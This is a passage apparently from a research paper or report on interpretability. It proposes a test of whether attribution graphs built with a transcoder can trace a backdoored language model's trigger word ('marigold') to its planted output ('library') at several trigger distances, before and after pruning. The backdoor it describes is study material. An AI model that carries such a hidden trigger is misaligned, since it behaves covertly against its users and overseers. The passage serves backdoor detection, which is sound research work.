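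A direct test could follow the design proposed for probes, with one backdoored model, one transcoder and the same three trigger distances. At each distance, researchers would measure how much of the influence on "library" the graph traces back to the code word, before and after pruning. They would also need the replacement score at each distance, because errors may be larger in long passages than in the short ones Ameisen and colleagues used to evaluate their graphs.

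If the influence were present before pruning but missing afterwards, the pruning rule would have removed it. If it were already missing from the full graph while the replacement score stayed high, researchers could examine the attention scores of "marigold" and its competitors. As with the other tools, they would need "daffodil" runs at every distance to check that the trigger itself still works, but here those runs would have to let the attention weights change.
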